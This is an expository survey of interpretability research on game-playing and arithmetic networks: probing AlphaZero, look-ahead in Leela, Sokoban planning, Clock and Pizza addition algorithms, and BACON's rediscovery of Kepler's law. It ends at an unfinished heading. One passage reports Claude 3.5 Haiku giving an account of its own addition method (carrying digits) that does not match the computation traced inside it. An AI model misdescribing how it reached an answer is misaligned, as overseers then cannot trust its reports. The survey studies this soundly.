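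McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network, which was trained without human games. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a chess engine with human chess knowledge written into it, and the team defined another 116. The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether the king is in check, to king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move.

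The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during its million steps of training. They scored the probes for numerical concepts by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

in which c is the concept's true value in a position, ĉ the probe's prediction and c̄ the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

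Many concepts were hard to decode anywhere in the network until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, scores rose quickly through the early layers and usually levelled off by the tenth. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports a score above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall evaluation after ten layers. Scores for a few concepts, many of them about pawns, stayed close to zero, so the method doesn't detect every concept tested.

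McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation made its largest errors. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because a separate search handles them, but AlphaZero's network probably has to account for them. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own evaluation, which resembles Stockfish's in most positions but differs in the middle of an exchange. The competing explanation here is another concept rather than a rule, and the probe's high average score hid the difference between the two concepts.

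According to the preprint, it is hard to separate competing concepts by editing the board. If a queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on the network's activity either. They did fit a formula that predicts the network's estimate of the winner from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the values that beginners learn, in which a rook is worth about five pawns and a queen nine. This shows only a correlation between piece counts and the network's output. A network that evaluated positions by mobility might produce similar weights without counting pieces, since queens are also the most mobile pieces.

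### Did AlphaZero repeat the history of chess?

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's first moves during training to those in five centuries of recorded games. They measured variety by entropy, which is zero if White always opens the same way and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all 20 legal first moves are equally likely. The last column below gives the number of equally likely moves that would have the same entropy.

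| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top human games, late 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

Human players at first overwhelmingly favoured advancing the king's pawn two squares and gradually took up other first moves, whereas AlphaZero started with all of them and narrowed its choices. The comparison is loose because the human record consists mostly of fairly expert play, with only 135 games from before 1800, while AlphaZero's includes weak play from early in training. Randomness deliberately added to self-play also kept AlphaZero's first moves varied.

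The order in which AlphaZero acquired concepts was more familiar. The number and value of the pieces mattered to its evaluation early on, while king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, reached a similar view by studying games between successive versions before he saw the other results. But piece values are probably the easiest useful predictor of the winner, so many kinds of learner might find them first.

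Chance can affect which human strategy a network comes to prefer. In the Ruy Lopez, experts rate the Berlin defence (knight to f6) and the pawn move to a6 about equally as replies for Black. Of four training runs, two ended up giving the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. A researcher with a single run might have reported that self-play had rediscovered the Berlin defence or had rejected it, depending on the run.

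### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Chess players often choose a move by working out what they would play after the opponent's reply. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's network does something similar when it runs without its search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares.

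In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should have information about the rook move while it is still choosing the knight move. The researchers guessed that this information would be stored at h4, the square where the rook lands.

To test the guess, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while patching in the activity of one square from the altered version. At layer 10, patching the destination of the follow-up move cut the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle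 had an average effect of only 0.55.

In a second, much smaller intervention, Jenner and colleagues set to zero a single connection in an attention head, a component that transformers use to pass information between positions. The head, in layer 12, often used this connection to carry information from the follow-up move's destination to the first move's destination. Without it, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe also predicted the follow-up move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

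Leela may simply recognise a familiar attacking pattern in which h4 matters, without working through any sequence of moves. The best evidence against this explanation comes from heads that link squares a particular piece could move between. When the follow-up was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's destination square. They did the same for knights and bishops. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to process what the piece would do after arriving. But a stored pattern might also include the rook's lines of attack, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to know the exact algorithm.

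They also chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination and found that the head in layer 12 matters mainly when the first move and the reply do. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, although the probe's accuracy was low by then. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made Leela switch to the other. A probe could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching gave no clear evidence that they affected Leela's choice of move, which is odd if Leela calculates as people do.

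### When the output contradicts the look-ahead

Even where look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The signs of look-ahead also appeared in the forgotten puzzles, and a probe could decode the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved ones.

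The solutions to the forgotten puzzles mostly involve sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's late layers favour safe play. They shifted the activity at layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The shift probably did more than stop caution from overriding finished calculations. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also led the network to solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer, and to fail 129 that it had previously got right. Aggressive moves are correct unusually often in puzzles, so a push towards aggression could raise the score even if caution had not overridden anything. Still, the decoded follow-up moves show that a researcher could correctly identify look-ahead in this network and wrongly predict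 its move.

### A bridge in Hex

Probing and behavioural testing can also give different dates for when an agent learned something. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, applied both to an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex. Two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board. One of the first things a new player learns is the bridge:

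```
.   .   X   .   .
  .   a   b   .
.   .   X   .   .
```

The two black pieces, marked X, don't touch, but Black can connect them even if White moves first. If White plays at a, Black plays at b, and vice versa.

To test whether the network represents bridges, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with a bridge and some with the same pieces scattered, and trained a probe to tell them apart. As a control, they trained another probe on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps all the information but destroys the shapes. To test whether the agent uses bridges, they built 100 boards on which the bridge decides the game. White plays in one of the bridge's two connecting cells, and Black loses unless it answers in the other.

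By the end of training, the agent passed both the behavioural tests and the probing tests for the bridge and similar connecting shapes. Its behavioural results started to improve before its probing results did, probably because of search. A program that simulates the next few moves will find that every answer except b loses, even if its network has no representation of a bridge. The network then learns to imitate the search, and probes can decode the concept.

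The early passes therefore don't show that the agent had the concept. As Lovering and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could pass all these tests by blocking any chain that is about to win. A bridge that nobody is attacking would help distinguish this rule from the concept. A player who understands bridges moves elsewhere, because filling in a or b wastes a turn.

In Hex, a dead cell is one that can't affect the result whichever player fills it, so people learn not to play there. At the end of training, the agent still played in dead cells in 25% of the tests. Training rewarded only winning, and a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided. The probes for dead cells also did worse than those for connecting shapes, so the probes and the behavioral tests agree here. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent makes mistakes on the same boards where the network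 fails to represent a concept, and they did not intervene on the network's activity.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one sits on a target. Solving a level usually requires planning because the player can't pull boxes, and one push into a corner can make the level impossible. Researchers have studied agents built on DRC, a recurrent network that carries its internal activity over from one move to the next. DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of how pushes change the board.

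Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would step onto the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, and did far better than a probe given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later actions better.

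They then edited the plan, using levels they had built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the activity pattern that the probe associates with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the required direction to the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

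| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random pattern | Box's route | Random pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, got a different result for the agent's own route when they tried to change single moves in difficult levels. Their probe for box directions was accurate, and editing with it produced one of the possible alternative pushes in 82.5% of cases. Their probe for the agent's direction was also fairly accurate, but editing with it worked in only 20.7% of cases, even by this generous measure.

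The two studies probably conflict because they tested different situations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the path the agent plans for itself affects its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. Bush and colleagues tested the agent's route in levels where it first had to walk to the boxes, while the 2024 tests included many moves that a box's path would have determined. An intervention can therefore fail because the researcher chose a moment when the network wasn't using the information.

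In the 2025 analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan without a probe by inspecting all 96 of the network's channels by hand. Each channel holds one number per square. They classed 59 as path channels, most of which are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier moves lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels that track the agent's path also worked in 53.2% of cases, so the earlier probe had partly been detecting activity that merely accompanies the plan.

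### Comparison with a known search algorithm

Bush and colleagues thought that the agent's planning resembled bidirectional search. The textbook version grows one set of positions forward from the start and another backward from the goal, until the two meet. By examining the network's weights, Taufeeque and colleagues found machinery that does much the same with paths:

1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
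2. Some weights extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Going straight has stronger weights than turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Using this account, they strengthened by a factor of 1.4 the weights that extend paths, which allowed the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level. An incorrect account would probably not have led them to that change.

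The process still differs from the textbook algorithm. The network extends paths for several boxes at once and doesn't keep a list of complete board positions. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, but the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. The agent tends to take short routes because they connect first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The 2024 study also looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. Extra thinking time didn't help more on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions. "Bidirectional search" is therefore a fair description of how the network builds a path, but not of how it chooses between paths.

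| Finding | Decodable | Used | Same algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Yes, for many concepts | Not tested by intervention | No evidence |
| Follow-up moves in Leela | Yes | Yes, in selected puzzles | Some form of look-ahead, with the steps unknown |
| Bridges in Hex | Yes | The agent makes the right move, possibly for another reason | No evidence |
| Plans in Sokoban | Yes | Yes | In part |

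The Sokoban study explains its network in the most detail because the network is small (1.29 million parameters, against Leela's 109 million) and its channels line up with the squares of the board. But it compares the network with an algorithm from computer science, and none of these studies checked whether people plan Sokoban levels this way. More than one algorithm can also fit what researchers observe inside a network, as with networks that do addition.

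### Finding only what one looks for

A probe can find only the concepts that a researcher has thought of. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* calls studying a machine through human knowledge "a bias that limits what we can discover". If researchers test a hundred human concepts and decode eighty, they have learned something about those hundred, but they don't know whether the eighty make up most or little of what the network computes.

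The AlphaZero results suggest that human concepts leave much of the network unexplained. Most concept scores stopped rising by about the tenth layer, so McGrath and colleagues concluded that their concepts described only the earlier part of the network. They also split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using a list of concepts, and could not explain most of the patterns in later layers. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label.

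Because of this objection, a list of decoded concepts can't show that a network plays chess as people do. The objection doesn't make the positive findings false, though. Probes trained on random labels scored zero, as did probes for some human concepts, so the method doesn't find every concept a researcher looks for.

Researchers can also look for concepts in the network's activity instead of starting from a human list. An earlier version of the same work, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), extracted candidate concepts from AlphaZero and kept those that could be taught to another program and were unusual in human games. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions to see whether people could understand and apply the concepts. This method can find concepts that a human list would miss, but it discards any that can't be taught to another program, which may include the least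 human parts of AlphaZero's play.

The choice of positions also limits the findings. McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from human games, where AlphaZero and a human expert are most likely to agree. A probe for liberties tested only on ordinary Go games might score almost perfectly on KataGo, even though KataGo has trouble with large rings of stones.

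## Addition: correct answers by routes people do not use

Schools teach a complete method for addition, so researchers can compare a network's method with it. They can't do the same for chess, because no player can write down everything that goes into choosing a move. To add 36 and 59 by the school method, a pupil adds the last digits to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1, then adds 1, 3 and 5 to get 9, which makes the answer 95. The pupil works from right to left because the tens digit depends on the carry.

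Every correct method of addition gives the same sum, so right answers can't show whether a system carries digits. Researchers have therefore examined the internal computations of language models and of much smaller networks trained only on addition.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They broke its internal activity into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 9". They traced how the features influenced one another as the model completed "36+59=".

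The model used two paths in parallel. In the path for approximate size, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the path for last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

Like most people, the model had memorised the sums of single digits. But the traced steps don't include carrying a 1, because the model's rough estimate of the sum supplies the tens digit.

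Anthropic's researchers tested this account by suppressing chosen features. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. This is good evidence for parallel paths, since in schoolbook addition the tens digit depends on the last digits.

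The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, but it is weak evidence against carrying, because a pupil who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98 by carrying. A better test would replace "ends in 9" with "ends in 0" and leave the approximate sizes alone. Carrying would then give 86, because 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry, whereas combining the approximate sum with the last digit would give 96, the closest number to 92 that ends in 6.

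The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues had the model predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959, so the correct year was 1995 (1959 + 36). They found the same feature for 6 + 9 active in this task. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model had learned a step it could reuse in different tasks.

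The traced features belong to a simplified replacement model that only approximates the original. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even in those cases, it captured a small fraction of what the model does, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could have other routes to the same sum that the tracing missed.

### The model's description of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

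They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal steps. Nothing in training forced the model's explanations to match how it adds.

The reply is therefore weak evidence about the method. Textbooks and websites often describe carrying, so the model would probably give this explanation whether or not it carried digits, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. This is also a form of leakage, since the model's training text contained the target rule. One example doesn't show that models always misdescribe their methods, and here the model did the sum in a single step. If a model writes out each column before answering, the written steps may be part of how it gets the answer.

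### Addition as rotation

Small networks are easier to examine thoroughly. Researchers often train them on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. This answer can also be found by adding angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. The sum is 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

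In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits to carry and no indication of which numbers were adjacent. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

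Nanda and colleagues found that the network had placed the numbers on circles. It stored a number a as the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. They describe the calculation as follows:

1. Look up the coordinates of both numbers, a and b.
2. Combine them to get the coordinates of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

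sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

On a single circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, which leaves little room for error. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high is next to the correct answer on the first circle but almost opposite it on the second. If all five circles counted equally, this wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

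A formula made of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas based on sines and cosines, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

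The evidence that this network uses circles is therefore very good. Whether it rediscovered a human method depends on how we describe what it does. Most people would recognise adding by turning a clock hand, but hardly anyone works out 8 + 7 by multiplying sines and cosines.

### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks reliably rediscover known algorithms. They named the method described above the "Clock" and compared two transformers trained on addition with 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, which can weight inputs differently depending on what they are. The other had fixed attention, which always weighted them equally. Both got every sum right, but the network with fixed attention used a different method, which the researchers called the "Pizza".

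The Pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 8 (240 degrees) and 7 (210 degrees) lies at 225 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock again. The midpoint between 11 and 2 lies at 15 degrees, and doubling gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Opposite directions give the same answer when doubled, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of pizza.

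This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 8 and 2 is the centre, which has no direction, and so is the midpoint between 7 and 1, but the first pair should give 10 and the second 8. A circle of 59 numbers has no exactly opposite pairs, but some are nearly opposite. The network uses several circles, which helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

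The two methods give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this difference in two ways. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in each number's coordinates. Averaging treats both numbers alike, so the Pizza's gradient symmetricity should be close to 100%. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's score depends heavily on the distance between the two numbers, as it should in the Pizza.

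| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The most direct evidence came from an intervention in which Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for pairs at certain distances, as the Pizza method predicts, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The intact networks made no mistakes to compare, so the researchers had to damage them to create cases that would distinguish their methods.

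Testing only the Clock formula would have been misleading here, because its fit might have seemed good. On single circles, it explained about 75% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained 99%.

Networks with stronger attention tended to use the Clock, those with wider layers tended to use the Pizza, and those in between may have mixed the two. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those methods to be analysed in future work.

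### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each unit responds to a group of possible answers that lie close together on one circle, and combining several circles leaves a single answer. The groups are only approximate, so the method also works when the modulus is 59, which is prime and therefore has no smaller factors to use.

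This account predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for both kinds of transformer and for simpler networks. But the account does not specify how a network combines the two angles, and Zhong and colleagues found that Clock and Pizza networks differ in this step. Two networks can therefore share this algorithm even though a finer description classes one as Clock and the other as Pizza.

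In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the finer difference too. They looked at the activity of all the units that share a circle, just after the attention layer. This activity should lie on the rim of a circle if the network has already added the angles, as the Clock requires, but fill a disc if it has only added the points. They found nearly the same disc in both kinds of transformer, including the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

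Across hundreds of trained networks, they also found that neither earlier measurement always separated fixed from ordinary attention. But their own statistics show a very strong difference in gradient symmetricity, which complicates the claim that the two are nearly the same. Networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both measurements, and a few of their units responded to the summed angle. The results fit a gradual difference better than two separate algorithms. Most of these networks seem to add points, and ordinary attention contributes some multiplication.

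*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) starts from the agreed finding that networks learn circles and studies how these circles emerge from random starting weights in a simpler two-layer network. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance differences at the start of training help decide which circles develop.

Circles also appear in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix, and used interventions to support the claim that they add with the Clock algorithm. A helix combines a position along a line with positions around circles, so it can store a number's approximate size and its last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths may be a similar process described in terms of features instead of geometry. Given the dispute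 over small networks, it would be worth testing whether a Pizza-like method explains the language models' results equally well.

### Several explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the usual criteria for explaining a mechanism allow many explanations rather than only one. More internal evidence may therefore not settle disagreements about a mechanism, as researchers usually hope it will.

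Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that the inputs include at least one 1 and aren't both 1. Another is to check for 1 followed by 0, then for 0 followed by 1, and accept either. The network was small enough for them to search it exhaustively in two ways.

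The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and then tried to assign a logical operation to each unit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. In the second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that might hold the intermediate values. They tested each match by activation patching, checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to match them to the network.

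The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second.

XOR is unusually easy to explain in several different ways because it has only four combinations of inputs. An explanation of addition over 113 numbers has to fit 12,769 pairs. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once also reduced the number of explanations, so more demanding behaviour seems to narrow the explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

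In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. They suggest stricter causal tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They also suggest checking explanations against several criteria. A more pragmatic option is to accept more than one explanation if each predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. The Pizza account does well by this standard because it predicted which sums would fail after the researchers removed circles.

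### Mappings that fit any algorithm

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the algorithm's intermediate values. They usually allow only linear maps, for much the same reason that they keep probes simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, almost any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof also assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different internal activity.

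Suppose a network adds without carrying digits, and each pair of numbers produces a distinct pattern inside it. A complicated enough map from these patterns to the steps of schoolbook addition could identify the pair, compute whether the schoolbook method would carry a 1, and label the pattern "carry" or "no carry". If an experimenter changed the label, the map could supply a new pattern that made the network give the answer the schoolbook method would give after the same change. The network would pass the test for carrying even though only the map had computed the carry. If any map were allowed, mechanistic equivalence would therefore mean no more than behavioural equivalence.

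Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They used flexible maps to align randomly initialized language models with an algorithm that identifies which person in a sentence receives something. The match was perfect, even though the models couldn't do the task.

They recommend that researchers state what they assume about how a network stores information, such as that it does so linearly. Linear maps prevent the trivial result but may miss a method that the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists have criticised linear maps both for allowing too much and for allowing too little. Some small recurrent networks store information non-linearly, but the paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable that way. The linear assumption is therefore reasonable for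 language models, although it could be wrong in a particular case.

As with probes, a comparison with an untrained network would help. Sutter and colleagues found that as language models trained, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match.

Sun and Toneva propose comparing two networks without describing how either works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every possible implementation of one is equivalent to every possible implementation of the other, and they estimate this from the similarity of the networks' internal activity. For addition, a researcher could build several networks that add by carrying digits and test whether a trained network's internal activity is similar to theirs.

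## Planetary motion: from Kepler's third law to Newton's force law

Schoolbook addition is a procedure, so researchers could look for its steps inside a network. A law of planetary motion is a relation between quantities, and a program can reach the same law in very different ways. It may have found the law in raw observations, or it may have supplied the last part of a formula that its designers had almost completed. To tell which, we need to know what people supplied, because leakage could come through the variables, the cleaned data, the permitted formulas, or any physics they built into the program.

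### The laws of Kepler and Newton

In 1609 Johannes Kepler published the law that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. He found his third law in 1618:

D³ / P² = constant

Here D is a planet's average distance from the Sun, and P is the time the planet takes to complete an orbit. The constant is 1 when D is in astronomical units (multiples of the Earth's average distance from the Sun) and P is in years.

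Isaac Newton later explained these patterns by a force. His law of gravitation is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. His second law of motion, F = ma, turns the force on a body into an acceleration a.

The inverse-square part of Newton's force law follows quickly from Kepler's third law if we treat an orbit as a circle. A planet moving in a circle of radius r with period P accelerates at 4π²r/P². By the third law, P² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Anyone who has both the third law and F = ma is therefore close to Newton's force law.

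For one light planet and a heavy sun, we can predict the next position either by continuing the ellipse or by calculating the force. Both methods give the same answer, so ellipse-fitting is a rival rule to Newton's law, and we can't distinguish the two rules from accurate orbits alone. A question about the force itself is a diagnostic case, because the force depends on the planet's mass while the orbit hardly does. A pair of bodies of similar mass is another diagnostic case. In the units above, under Newton's theory, D³/P² equals their combined mass in solar masses, which is 2 for two stars like the Sun.

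### How BACON found the third law

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed from the late 1970s. It had no neural network. It searched for formulas with a few hand-written rules:

- If two columns of numbers rise together, consider their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, consider their product.
- If a column is constant, report a law.

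The table applies these rules to figures that Wolfram (2019) lists in *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law*, except for Jupiter's distance. That figure comes from Tycho Brahe's observations, as given by Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*.

| | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
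| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.281 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so the first step is to try D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the next step is to multiply it by D, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the last step is to multiply them, which gives D³/P², and this value is the same for all three planets.

The first version, BACON.1, worked on three invented planets, whose distances (D) of 1, 4 and 9 and periods (P) of 1, 8 and 27 were chosen to fit the law exactly. BACON.3 used realistic figures for the six planets that Kepler knew. It received each planet's distance and its changing angle against a fixed star, and first calculated how fast the angle grew (4.091 degrees a day for Mercury, 0.986 for the Earth). It then combined this speed, s, with D until it reached a term, D³s², that was about 0.971 for every planet. Since s is proportional to 1/P, this is equivalent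 to Kepler's third law.

Heeffer points out that many other formulas fit the three invented planets, including

P = (11D² + 85D − 36) / 60

This formula also gives exactly 1, 8 and 27. At Jupiter's distance it gives 11.7 years, within about 1% of the true value, but at Mercury's distance it gives a negative orbital period. Heeffer suspects that BACON.1 missed this formula because its developers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law.

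This is partly right, since rules that only form ratios and products could never produce that formula. But a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can fit any three planets at different distances, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. Fitting three planets does support Kepler's law, which has only one adjustable number. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that the same approach also found versions of the ideal gas law and Coulomb's law of electrical force, among others. Those laws are mostly products and ratios too, which suggests that the rules suited a family of laws rather than just one.

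### Who chose the columns?

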